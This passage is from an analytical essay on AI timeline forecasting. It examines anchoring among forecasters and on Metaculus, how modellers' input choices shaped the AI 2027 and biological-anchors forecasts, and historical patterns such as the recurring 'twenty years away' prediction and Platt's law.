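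Kokotajlo's and Metaculus's forecasts both moved later during 2025, which is consistent with anchoring, but the records are too rough to estimate how much weight Metaculus forecasters gave to his forecast. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later between February 2025 and January 2026. In the saved copies, Metaculus's median for general AI moved less than nine months later over roughly the same period, while 80,000 Hours reports a move of two years. If copying Kokotajlo explained the whole change, his weight would be about 0.3 based on the saved copies and 0.8 based on the 80,000 Hours figure.

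Copying probably doesn't explain the whole change, because important news about AI arrived around the same time as nearly every report. AI 2027 came out 16 days after METR's first time-horizon paper and 13 days before OpenAI released o3. Google released Gemini 3 in the month that Kokotajlo gave a date of "around 2030". The general AI median moved earlier by seven months between 26 February and 15 March 2026, before the AI Futures Project published its April update, so that update can't have caused the move. The new models are a more likely cause, and the project listed them among its reasons for moving its forecast earlier. Forecasters often publish updates because new models have come out, so even a report that appears just before a change in the median may not have caused it.

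### The opposite moves of 2026

The best apparent evidence against simple anchoring comes from late 2025 to mid-2026, when the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier while Metaculus forecasters may have moved theirs for weakly general AI later. The Metaculus median was 17 October 2027 at the end of October 2025, but two copies of the Metaculus question list from 26 July 2026 give different dates. One shows 3 September 2027, six weeks earlier than the October median, and the other shows 23 August 2028, ten months later.

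Even if the later date is correct, forecasters may have become more impressed by AI. In February 2025 they gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by late December 2025, 50% by October 2027 and 75% by March 2032. If they had since learned only that it hadn't arrived by late July 2026, linear interpolation would rule out about a third of their original probability and put the median of the rest around September 2030. A median of August 2028 is two years earlier than that. Both groups could have been responding to faster progress, with Metaculus also adjusting for the time that had passed.

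The resolution rules could also widen the gap between the dates. Metaculus requires a single unified system that passes several tests, one of which involves the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market on Manifold, one trader gave those two requirements as the reason for betting against it. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder only has to do software engineering. A much better coding agent would bring that milestone closer, even if nobody tested whether one system could meet all of Metaculus's conditions. The general AI question is even further from coding, because the system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, according to a description on Longterm Wiki.

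The rules are therefore a plausible explanation for any opposite moves. If they are the right explanation, the two groups were forecasting different events, and the moves would be weak evidence about whether either group was copying the other.

The Manifold market is also a small test of anchoring, because its description quoted the Metaculus median forecast at the time, which was 18 October 2025. Traders who accepted that forecast should have given weakly general AI a better than even chance of arriving by the end of 2025, but a saved copy of the market shows a price of 29%. This is only weak evidence that traders didn't anchor on the Metaculus date, because the market had different rules and the price may date from long after it opened.

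### What forecasters give as their reasons

Some forecasters say that other people influenced their timelines. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024. He thinks this was probably because progress was faster than he expected, and perhaps because of "further digesting Ajeya's update". By mid-2024 he had moved to 2035, at least partly because he had spent a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner. That is close to an admission of herding, although those people may also have given him good arguments.

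Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, convinced him. He added that a slowdown in one kind of AI training had probably shaped his intuitions and made him receptive to the argument. In August he said late 2029 after talking with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he broadly shared. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to the views of AI company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner than it did.

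In most of these cases, forecasters were responding to arguments or measurements, and sometimes they resisted a number they had seen. In April 2025, two versions of the AI 2027 timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland kept his own median at 2030 because he thought the model might be missing something. In 2021, he had discounted early dates from people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted people who already expected them.

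These accounts can't rule out anchoring, because people usually don't notice it. Nobody in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment would have given the wheel as a reason for their estimate. Memory is also unreliable, and Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he made two of his changes.

Comments on Metaculus could show how often ordinary forecasters cite reports. In October 2025, none of the five most prominent "key factors" on the weakly general AI page cited a report, but this is weak evidence. The five included a war over Taiwan and a joke about an AI going to art school in Vienna, and three of them had one vote or none.

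The XPT gives better evidence that seeing other people's forecasts doesn't always produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues report that its superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion, whereas the Zurich students' guesses about Swiss crime figures moved much closer together within five rounds. People who have thought hard about a question may be less willing to copy others than those students were. But the XPT finding is about risk, and forecasters may be more willing to change their timelines.

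In late 2025, Kokotajlo and others moved their forecasts to later dates. Sarma and colleagues also treat this as a sign that forecasters were following evidence instead of anchoring on their old positions. It is good evidence that those forecasters could change their minds, but it doesn't show whether their readers were following the evidence or the forecasters.

### The date that reached the public

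Someone who anchors on a report may anchor on a date that differs from its author's forecast. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, and many readers took that year as a firm prediction. For its forecasters, 2027 was closer to the mode, the single most likely year, than to the median, which falls later when a distribution has a long tail of later dates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

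The difference caused confusion when the project published a new model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project says the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied it had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also compared its old mode with a result from the new model that used median settings, which made the change look bigger than it was. Lifland's median moved four years, from 2031 to 2035, but a reader who compared 2035 with 2027 would see a move of eight.

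In the copying model, a reader who gives 0.6 weight to 2027 instead of Lifland's 2031 ends up with a date more than two years earlier than if he had used 2031. Headlines about Metaculus can have a similar effect. The 2023 headline about "human-like AI by 2026" came from a Metaculus question about weakly general AI, once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A reader could easily have taken the date for a forecast of full AGI.

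### What an event study would need

Economists measure the effect of news with event studies, which compare a price just before and just after an announcement. It isn't clear that anyone has done this for an AI timelines report. Comparing Metaculus medians saved months apart can't isolate a report's effect, because too much else happens in between.

A good study would need daily forecasts from the same people before and after a report, on a question with fixed rules. The Metaculus median gives more weight to recent forecasts, so it can change without anyone changing their mind, for example if a famous report attracts new forecasters who already expect AGI soon. The researchers would also have to know when people first learned the date the report predicts, which may be weeks before publication if drafts circulate, and compare the change in forecasts after the report with the change after model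 releases when no report appears.

Even then, researchers could easily miss a modest effect. The AI Futures Project's 1.5-year move in April 2026 would shift other people's dates by about 11 months at a weight of 0.6, but by less than four months at a weight of 0.2. The general AI median had just moved by seven months in less than three weeks. With changes of that size, researchers would need many reports to detect a small effect, and only a handful have been widely read.

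Real-money markets could discourage anchoring, since traders who copy a bad date lose money. Prices often move after major model releases, but this doesn't show whether traders also respond to reports. Sarma and colleagues warn that few people trade on distant events, so a rich trader can move the price, and some traders have a stake in AI companies.

An experiment would separate anchoring from learning more cleanly. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to see a report's date without its arguments, its arguments without its date, both, or neither. If seeing the date alone changed forecasts as much as seeing the whole report, forecasters would be copying the date. AI Impacts already randomizes which questions its respondents get, so it could add a test like this to its next survey.

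## How modellers' choices fit results to prior beliefs

A modeller can still anchor on an expected date even when a formal model calculates the forecast, because the modeller chooses what goes into the calculation and usually has a date in mind before starting. If those choices lean towards numbers that give the expected date, the model reproduces the modeller's opinion, and a reader who treats the model and the modeller as two sources counts that opinion twice.

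### The weights in biological anchors

Cotra's six estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI imply dates that span decades. On her growth assumptions, a developer could afford the smallest, based on one human lifetime, by about 2025, and the largest, based on all of evolution, in the 2060s at the earliest. Her median of 2052 depends largely on the weights she gave the six estimates, which she set by judgment.

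Small changes in the weights move the median by years. Suppose that by the late 2040s a developer can certainly afford the compute in the lifetime estimate but certainly can't afford the compute in the evolution estimate. Someone who thinks evolution is irrelevant could move its 10% weight to the lifetime estimate. That would add 10 percentage points to the cumulative probability for each year around then and bring the median forward to about 2047.

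This shows that a different modeller could have used the same biology and the same computing trends to support a quite different date. It isn't evidence that Cotra chose her weights to get 2052. Two years later her personal forecast was 2040, so she was willing to disagree with her own model.

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks the whole method. It opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to predict strong AI by about 2010. In Yudkowsky's view, such estimates reveal very little about when AGI will arrive, because researchers needn't build it the way biology built the brain. He pointed out that Cotra's approach implied a computing requirement about ten trillion times the single-brain figure that earlier forecasters had used. If estimates based on the same organ can differ that much, the result depends more on which quantity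 the modeller chooses than on how accurately it is measured.

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had made Cotra's report sound as if it assumes today's machine-learning methods will produce TAI. Karnofsky used the model to set limits on the date, not to pinpoint it. The report had already allowed for other routes to TAI. Because researchers might find one, Cotra thought TAI was more likely to arrive by the later years of the forecast than the model implied.

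Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. He argued that the dates are an upper limit only if a better method of building AI would need less computation than the model assumes. But researchers who don't know how to build AI might waste far more computation than biology did, in which case the dates are too early. Anyone who uses the model as a limit has to decide which error is larger on grounds outside the model.

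Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's forecast was too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. The blog's later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", even though most of the report's contested assumptions had held up.

### How AI 2027 dated the superhuman coder

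The timelines model behind AI 2027 is the best case to study in detail because its code was public, outsiders critiqued it thoroughly, and its authors replied at length. It forecasts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The model has two methods. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025. The forecaster chooses how fast the horizon will grow and how long it must be for an AI to count as a superhuman coder. The code calculates when the horizon will reach that length, adds some months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and then shortens the wait to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

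The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. The forecaster estimates when AI will match the best humans on those tasks, and then how long it will take to overcome the remaining obstacles, such as working on larger and messier software projects.

The scenario's date came before the timelines model. In his AXRP interview, Lifland says that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. They built the model much later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and Lifland describes the model as mainly an explanation of their reasoning. One would expect this order if the model were a justification for the date, but the order doesn't settle the matter, since people can have good reasons for a belief before they write them down.

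### A curve that reaches infinity

The most disputed choice was the shape of the growth curve. Lifland gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long, and 10% to something slower. The remaining 45% went to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then n doublings take

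T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months.

With T at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, any number of doublings takes less than 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of his main objections was that this curve gives nearly the same answer wherever it starts. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a ten-year horizon. Without any allowance for AI speeding up research, the curve reaches that in about 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. When someone ran the whole model from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the other curves are sensitive to the starting point.

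The same property can create agreement between forecasters. Nikola Jurkovic, who supplied the other main set of inputs, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of only six weeks, about an eightieth of Lifland's ten years. That difference moves the forecast date by 28 months if the horizon doubles steadily every 4.5 months, but by only about eight months on the superexponential curve. Two people who disagree greatly about the required horizon can therefore get similar dates because they both accepted the same curve.

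AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the nanosecond test changes the starting time horizon but wrongly holds the current doubling time fixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo think how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. If AI had a horizon of only 15 nanoseconds today, doublings should be much slower now and speed up to 4.5 months only once the horizon reached 15 minutes. By that rule, the forecast depends heavily on the starting point, since starting from 15 nanoseconds would delay a superhuman coder by about 160 years.

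This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the curve. AI Futures Project gives two arguments for the curve. The first is that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. The second is that long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a thousand-year task may need to learn little more to do a two-thousand-year one.

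Both arguments concern very long tasks. They give some reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but much less reason to think it had begun to bend at 15 minutes, or that 10% was the right amount. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they were almost identical on past results. By 2030, one curve predicted an infinite task length and the other only a few months.

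Lifland later tried to estimate d without seeing what his answers implied. He judged how hard it would be to get from one-hour to four-hour tasks, from one week to four weeks, and from one year to four years. Comparing hours with weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. If the current doubling takes 4.5 months, a d of 0.93 makes the horizon infinite after 64 months, and a d of 0.7 does so after 15. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

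### What the corrections changed

titotal also found an outright mistake. The code had to estimate how much AI was speeding up research at each point between the present, when the speed-up was about 1.1 times, and the arrival of a superhuman coder, when Lifland put it at 8.5. Halfway there, the code used 3.06, while Lifland had intended 1.87. Run backwards, it implied that AI had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been with no AI at all.

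Fixing this bug alone would have made the median nine months later. AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Together, the corrections and improvements moved the time-horizon method's median, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably concluded that 2027 was still a serious possibility, but the median had moved by more than two years.

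For the RE-Bench half of the second method, the written explanation showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code didn't use it. Instead, each forecaster entered their own date for when AI would match the best humans. AI Futures Project replied that the fitted curve had informed those dates, that the explanation included the forecasters' adjustments, and that it has since made this clearer. The dates were still judgments, and a reader who saw the curve could easily have thought they came from data.

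The clearest case of working backwards from a date is a graph that the project shared widely. It showed the time horizon rising through 2025 and 2026 to the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario. Lifland had set a simplified curve to reach that level at roughly the scenario's date, rather than plotting the timelines model's output, and a coding error then distorted the curve's shape. When OpenAI's next models scored close to the curve, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander cited this as modest support for the forecast. The project has since apologised for the error and relabelled the graph. It points out that the model's own central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better against that path.

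A commenter suspected that Lifland and his colleagues had chosen the inputs to fit their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it implicitly to some extent. He agreed that having so many free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecasts.

### When the model disagreed with its authors

The AI Futures Project's replacement model of December 2025 changed its authors' beliefs, which it could not have done if it only returned them. With median inputs, it put the superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old model's time-horizon method had given January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one.

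AI Futures Project breaks down the larger of the two gaps, about five years. Roughly two years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computation that experiments use. Revised estimates of other inputs, mostly related to the time horizon, added the last year. Only about 0.6 of the five years came from METR's 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected, which suggests that the earlier date also depended mostly on the modellers' choices.

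Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland fully accepted the new model's result. Kokotajlo wrote that it conflicted with his intuition about where AI was heading, but that he was mostly going with the model. He still felt that full automation of coding couldn't be more than five years away. Lifland set his own median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with the first model, and the later corrections supported his adjustment.

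The authors use their judgment to choose the inputs, revise that judgment after seeing the output, and then adjust the output. This is a reasonable way to think, but by the end nobody can separate the model's contribution from theirs. If the errors in the model's date and the authors' own date have a correlation of 0.8, the two dates together carry about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasts.

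### Tuning or learning

Modellers are supposed to change an input when they find new evidence about it. Changing it because of the forecast date it gives is tuning. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart, and the modeller may not know which they are doing.

Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision is hard to judge. Claude Opus 4.6 led him to cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling time of four months.

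The change could well reflect something Kokotajlo learned. The threshold depends on how useful an AI with a given horizon is in real work, which METR's tests don't measure. If Opus 4.6 helped programmers more than Kokotajlo had expected from its measured horizon, then an AI with a shorter horizon could replace them. But AI Futures Project had also added Opus 4.6's test results to the data behind the faster doubling time. If Kokotajlo was impressed by much the same ability that METR had measured, then that ability moved his forecast twice, through both the doubling time and the threshold.

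One test of whether a modeller is fitting results to a prior belief is whether the opposite observation would have led to the opposite change. If Opus 4.6 had scored well on METR's tests but disappointed programmers, would Kokotajlo have raised the threshold to nine years? In December he had listed some of the evidence that would change his forecast. For example, he would shorten his timelines if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and lengthen them if it grew twofold or less. He made no such commitment about the threshold, and had openly wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years.

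Modellers can also tune a model without deliberately changing any number, by checking surprising results more carefully than expected ones. They quickly find a bug that gives an absurd date, but may not find one that gives a plausible date before publication. The speed-up bug might be an example, since it helped produce dates close to the scenario's. But Lifland thought those dates were too early, so expectation can't fully explain why the bug was missed. He says the project would have caught it by checking the model against past years before publishing.

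### How much room the choices leave

Even without a bug or a superexponential curve, a forecaster can get very different dates from the same measurement. Suppose AI agents can now complete 12-hour tasks at whatever success rate the forecaster cares about. The forecaster might set the target at a working month (167 hours), a working year (2,000 hours) or three working years (6,000 hours), and might assume that the horizon doubles every four months or every seven. In the last two columns, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, as in Lifland's later median.

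| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Starting at 4 months, then shortening | Starting at 7 months, then shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| One year | 2.5 years | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Three years | 3.0 years | 5.2 years | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |

With steady doublings, the wait ranges from 1.3 to 5.2 years, or from spring 2028 to early 2032 if counted from the end of 2026. Informed people have defended every target in the table. Kokotajlo has used both of the longer targets, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats one month at 80% reliability as the point where AI might start to speed up AI research substantially.

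A forecaster who already expects the event in three years can get that answer in several ways. One is to combine a target of three working years with a four-month doubling time, and another is to combine a target of about ten and a half weeks with a seven-month doubling time. In the first case AI is improving quickly but is far from the target, while in the second it is improving slowly but is close to the target. If two modellers published these forecasts, their dates would match even though they disagreed about both inputs.

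The range is still limited, as no combination in the table gives 20 years. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can't reach that date by adjusting the target and doubling time within these bounds. They would have to say that the trend will break, or that METR's tasks are a poor guide to the real work. titotal made a similar point with six curves, none of which he endorsed. Five gave superhuman coders within about ten years, and in the sixth progress levelled off without ever producing them.

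### Three calculations by the same people

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more methods of forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The project reports that both gave dates close to those from the time-horizon method. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods had "independently" given basically the same answer, and became slightly more confident as a result.

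For the speed-up method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028, close to the mid-2028 median he already held.

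Other defensible inputs give quite different dates. Staff at Anthropic estimated in an internal survey that AI made them four times as fast, which would cut the wait to about 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, based on a METR study, was a speed-up of 1.04 times, which would lengthen the wait to about 45 months. He chose a doubling time of five months partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whereas Anthropic's surveys suggested about three and a half months.

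The project's forecasters considered whether they had biased the three methods towards the same answer. A note to the update says they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, but did their best not to look at results while choosing inputs. Lifland, however, had seen the simplified speed-up model's results before he set his inputs for that method. Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs without calculating the results in his head. Choosing inputs without seeing the results gives some protection against bias, but someone who has worked on timelines for years knows whether changing an input will make the forecast date earlier or later.

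The three methods also share most of their steps. Each one sets how capable AI must be to replace programmers, and the same model then projects when AI will reach that level. An error in that projection would move all three dates together. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the three provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent methods. Their agreement does suggest that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of the time horizon, which had been the project's main worry about its earlier forecasts.

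### What a flawed model is good for

titotal's broader complaint was that people were basing life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor much data behind it. He declined to offer a better one, because he thought any precise forecast would encourage overconfidence, and advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with modelling are better than vibes alone. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school has to assume something about AGI, even if only that it is too far off to matter. That person can't plan around "extreme uncertainty" alone, because the plan would differ depending on whether it means spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years or taking seriously the company executives who expect AGI very soon.

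The best argument for explicit models is that other people can find their mistakes by reading the code or changing the assumptions, neither of which is possible with a survey answer. titotal found the speed-up bug because the code was public. Nobody could have found the same mistake in Kokotajlo's intuition, where it might have had just as much influence. Hadshar replaced Cotra's growth assumptions and showed that this changed the forecast by about forty years.

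Forecasters can also use a model to check whether a forecast is consistent with their other beliefs. One defender of AI 2027 saw the timelines model as a test of whether the scenario required a sharp break with existing trends. Passing such a test has some value, but titotal's curves show that passing is easy when the modeller can choose the curve's shape. Failing would be more informative, because a forecaster who finds that no reasonable inputs produce their date learns that the date depends on the trends changing.

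### Ways to limit tuning

The simplest safeguard is to fix the inputs before seeing the result. Lifland's blind estimates of d are a small example, and they were useful because they were inconsistent with each other and with the curve he was using. Modellers could go further and publish their thresholds before each new round of METR results, along with what would lead them to change those thresholds. They would then have to give a reason for any later change, and readers could compare it with the original commitment.

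Blind estimates don't help if the modeller has already chosen a structure that favours one answer. Publishing the full range of outputs helps more, if that range covers different structures as well as different numbers. The original AI 2027 model's uncertainty looked more thorough than it was, because it ran many simulations with varied inputs but used the same 10% shortening in every superexponential run and started every run from exactly 15 minutes. Lifland soon added uncertainty about the 10%. Readers can now enter their own values in the newer model on its website.

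Outsiders can also run the model themselves. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader of AI 2027 describes setting the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero because the assumption looked suspect. Lifland estimates that someone who did that but accepted the rest of his revised model would still get more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. So the assumption strongly affects the median, but the possibility of an early date doesn't depend entirely on it.

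Outsiders who run a model also have prior beliefs, and their results will partly reflect them. When the forecasting group FutureSearch supplied its own inputs to the original AI 2027 model, the median was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 for the project's forecasters. All of them used the same code and had access to the same METR data, so the difference of four or five years came from their choice of inputs.

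## The recurring forecast of fifteen to twenty-five years

One suggestion is that a modeller who works towards an expected date gets that date from habit. On this view, people put human-level AI about twenty years away no matter when they are asked. Twenty years is close enough to be interesting and far enough off that nobody will soon prove them wrong. If survey respondents, platform forecasters and individual experts all do this, their dates will match even if they share no evidence and have never read one another's work.

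This view can be tested. If habit determines how many years away forecasters place AI, that number should stay the same from one decade to the next, so the forecast date should move one year later every year.

### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known evidence for this recurring forecast comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper draws on 257 statements about the future of AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected by searching the literature back to 1950. Only 95 of the statements gave a date for human-level AI.

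Few of the 95 forecasts gave a clear 50% date, so Armstrong read them and reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the median answer from a survey, and the stated year if someone gave even odds of AI by then. If someone gave a date only for a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. Some phrases, such as "within thirty years", were hard to code because they could mean a range with a midpoint 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away.

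Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. That is a real cluster, but it includes only 36% of the predictions. The usual explanation is that someone who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important but will probably have retired before the prediction fails. Armstrong and Sotala expected expertise to help very little, because people forecasting human-level AI had never had feedback on whether they were right.

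Experts seemed about as likely as others to predict that AI was fifteen to twenty-five years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell in this window, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and how far away they had placed AI followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer forecasts might well suffer from the same biases as the failed ones.

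### What the re-examination corrected

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at a date, not whether that person was an expert. In that column, 62 entries had the label "expert authority", which roughly means that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained opinion. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers could count as an expert. Five people, including Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

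Armstrong then counted again, using four groups based on what people actually worked on and a window of 10 to 25 years.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, although some contain so few people that the percentages are rough. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date in the window, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The cluster also looks weaker than before, since 36% of predictions fell within a ten-year window in the original count, but the same share fell within a window of about fifteen years in the new one.

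According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the 95 entries also included duplicates, survey averages and several predictions by the same person within a few years. AI Impacts removed these and added some missing predictions. In the resulting set of 65, the median prediction put AI 30 years away.

The comparison with failed predictions doesn't work either, because predictions with short waits fail first. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, 21 of the ten-year predictions have failed, along with 11 of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up 64% of the failures but only a third of all predictions. So if people's prediction habits stay the same, failed predictions should have shorter waits than the full set. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical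 and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes this point and adds that a close match would suggest that newer predictions differ from older ones.

A direct comparison gives better evidence of the habit. Predictions made before 2000 had a median date of 2024, and those made since had a median of 2042. The wait between a prediction and its predicted date had a similar distribution in both periods, and its correlation with the year of the prediction was 0.13. If everyone had predicted the same date, the wait would have shrunk by a year each year and the correlation would have been clearly negative. But people made most of the 65 predictions within about twenty years of one another, so the wait had little time to change.

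The earliest forecasts don't fit the pattern of a constant wait. All six from before 1980 were below the 30-year median, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Open Philanthropy notes a claim that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, began a project at Stanford in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. However, an early survey of 63 researchers by Donald Michie had a median of 50 years, though it seems to have offered no options between 20 and 50. Early sceptics are also missing from the public predictions. Armstrong's original blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, explains that they tended to call AI impossible, so he had no date to record.

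People who volunteer a prediction may also differ from people who answer a survey. AI Impacts found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than similar groups did in public statements, though about half of the surveys showed no clear difference. Some of the cluster could therefore come from who chooses to speak, since someone who expects AI in 150 years has little reason to write an article about it.

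Even a perfectly constant wait wouldn't prove that people were answering from habit. Suppose AI has the same chance, h, of arriving in any year, however long researchers have already been trying. The median wait is then always

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − h).

If AI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year until it does, the median wait is about 23 years. Someone who believed this would forecast 2003 when asked in 1980 and 2033 when asked in 2010, and would be reasoning correctly both times. The belief isn't absurd if AI depends on an insight that could come at any time. Armstrong and Sotala compare such insights to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved.

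### Thirty years away, or just before one dies

Platt's law is the half-joking claim that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. It goes back to a remark by the writer Charles Platt. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and added that according to Platt, AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid the same charge, Vinge gave fixed dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

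Yudkowsky revived the law in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* while criticising biological anchors, whose 2020 forecast had a median 32 years away. He imagined Open Philanthropy replying that the method would have pointed to about 2050 whenever someone tried it. If true, this would be a good defence, because running the method in 1990 would have given a wait of sixty years. In any case, one match with the law proves little, since every forecast has some wait.

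Astral Codex Ten checked the law against famous examples. In 1988 Moravec forecast 2010, and in 2001 Kurzweil forecast 2023. Both dates were 22 years ahead, which fits Armstrong and Sotala's window better than it fits thirty years. The blog counts Vinge's forecast as exactly thirty years, but that was his upper limit. Armstrong's midpoint rule turns Vinge's fixed dates into 2017, which was 24 years ahead, so the same page of Vinge's text can be read as a forecast of either 30 or 24 years.

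Matthew Barnett fitted a line to AI Impacts' data as a more formal test. With every prediction included, the data seemed to support the law poorly. When he left out predictions later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the data seemed to support it better, and the median wait was 25 years. According to the blog, the claim that forecast dates move later by about a year per year is roughly true if one compares 1960 with the early 2020s, but not obviously true after 1980.

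The Maes-Garreau law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She reported in 1993 that the dates fell around the time the predictors would turn seventy, but she didn't keep the data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, named the law after her and the journalist Joel Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Kelly collected another set of predictions, and half of them fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lived to 100. This is weak support, because under that assumption a 50-year-old could choose almost any date in the next half-century and still fit the law.

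Armstrong and Sotala found little sign of the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. Some would do so by coincidence, for example if a 55-year-old said 25 years out of habit. In AI Impacts' cleaned data, the correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. If the law held, 30-year-olds would predict a wait about forty years longer than 70-year-olds, and the correlation would be strongly negative. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still hold for mind uploading, because uploading could save the predictor from death, while human-level AI would not do so directly.

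### How the wait has changed since 2016

Repeated surveys and forecasting questions are a better test than scattered statements because they cover the same event each time. The table compares their median dates with the dates expected if the forecast wait had stayed constant.

| Source | When | Median | Wait in years | Median if the wait had stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2061 |
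| | 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2067 |
| | 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2068 |
| | December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2069 |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2020 | About 2070 | 50 | 2070 |
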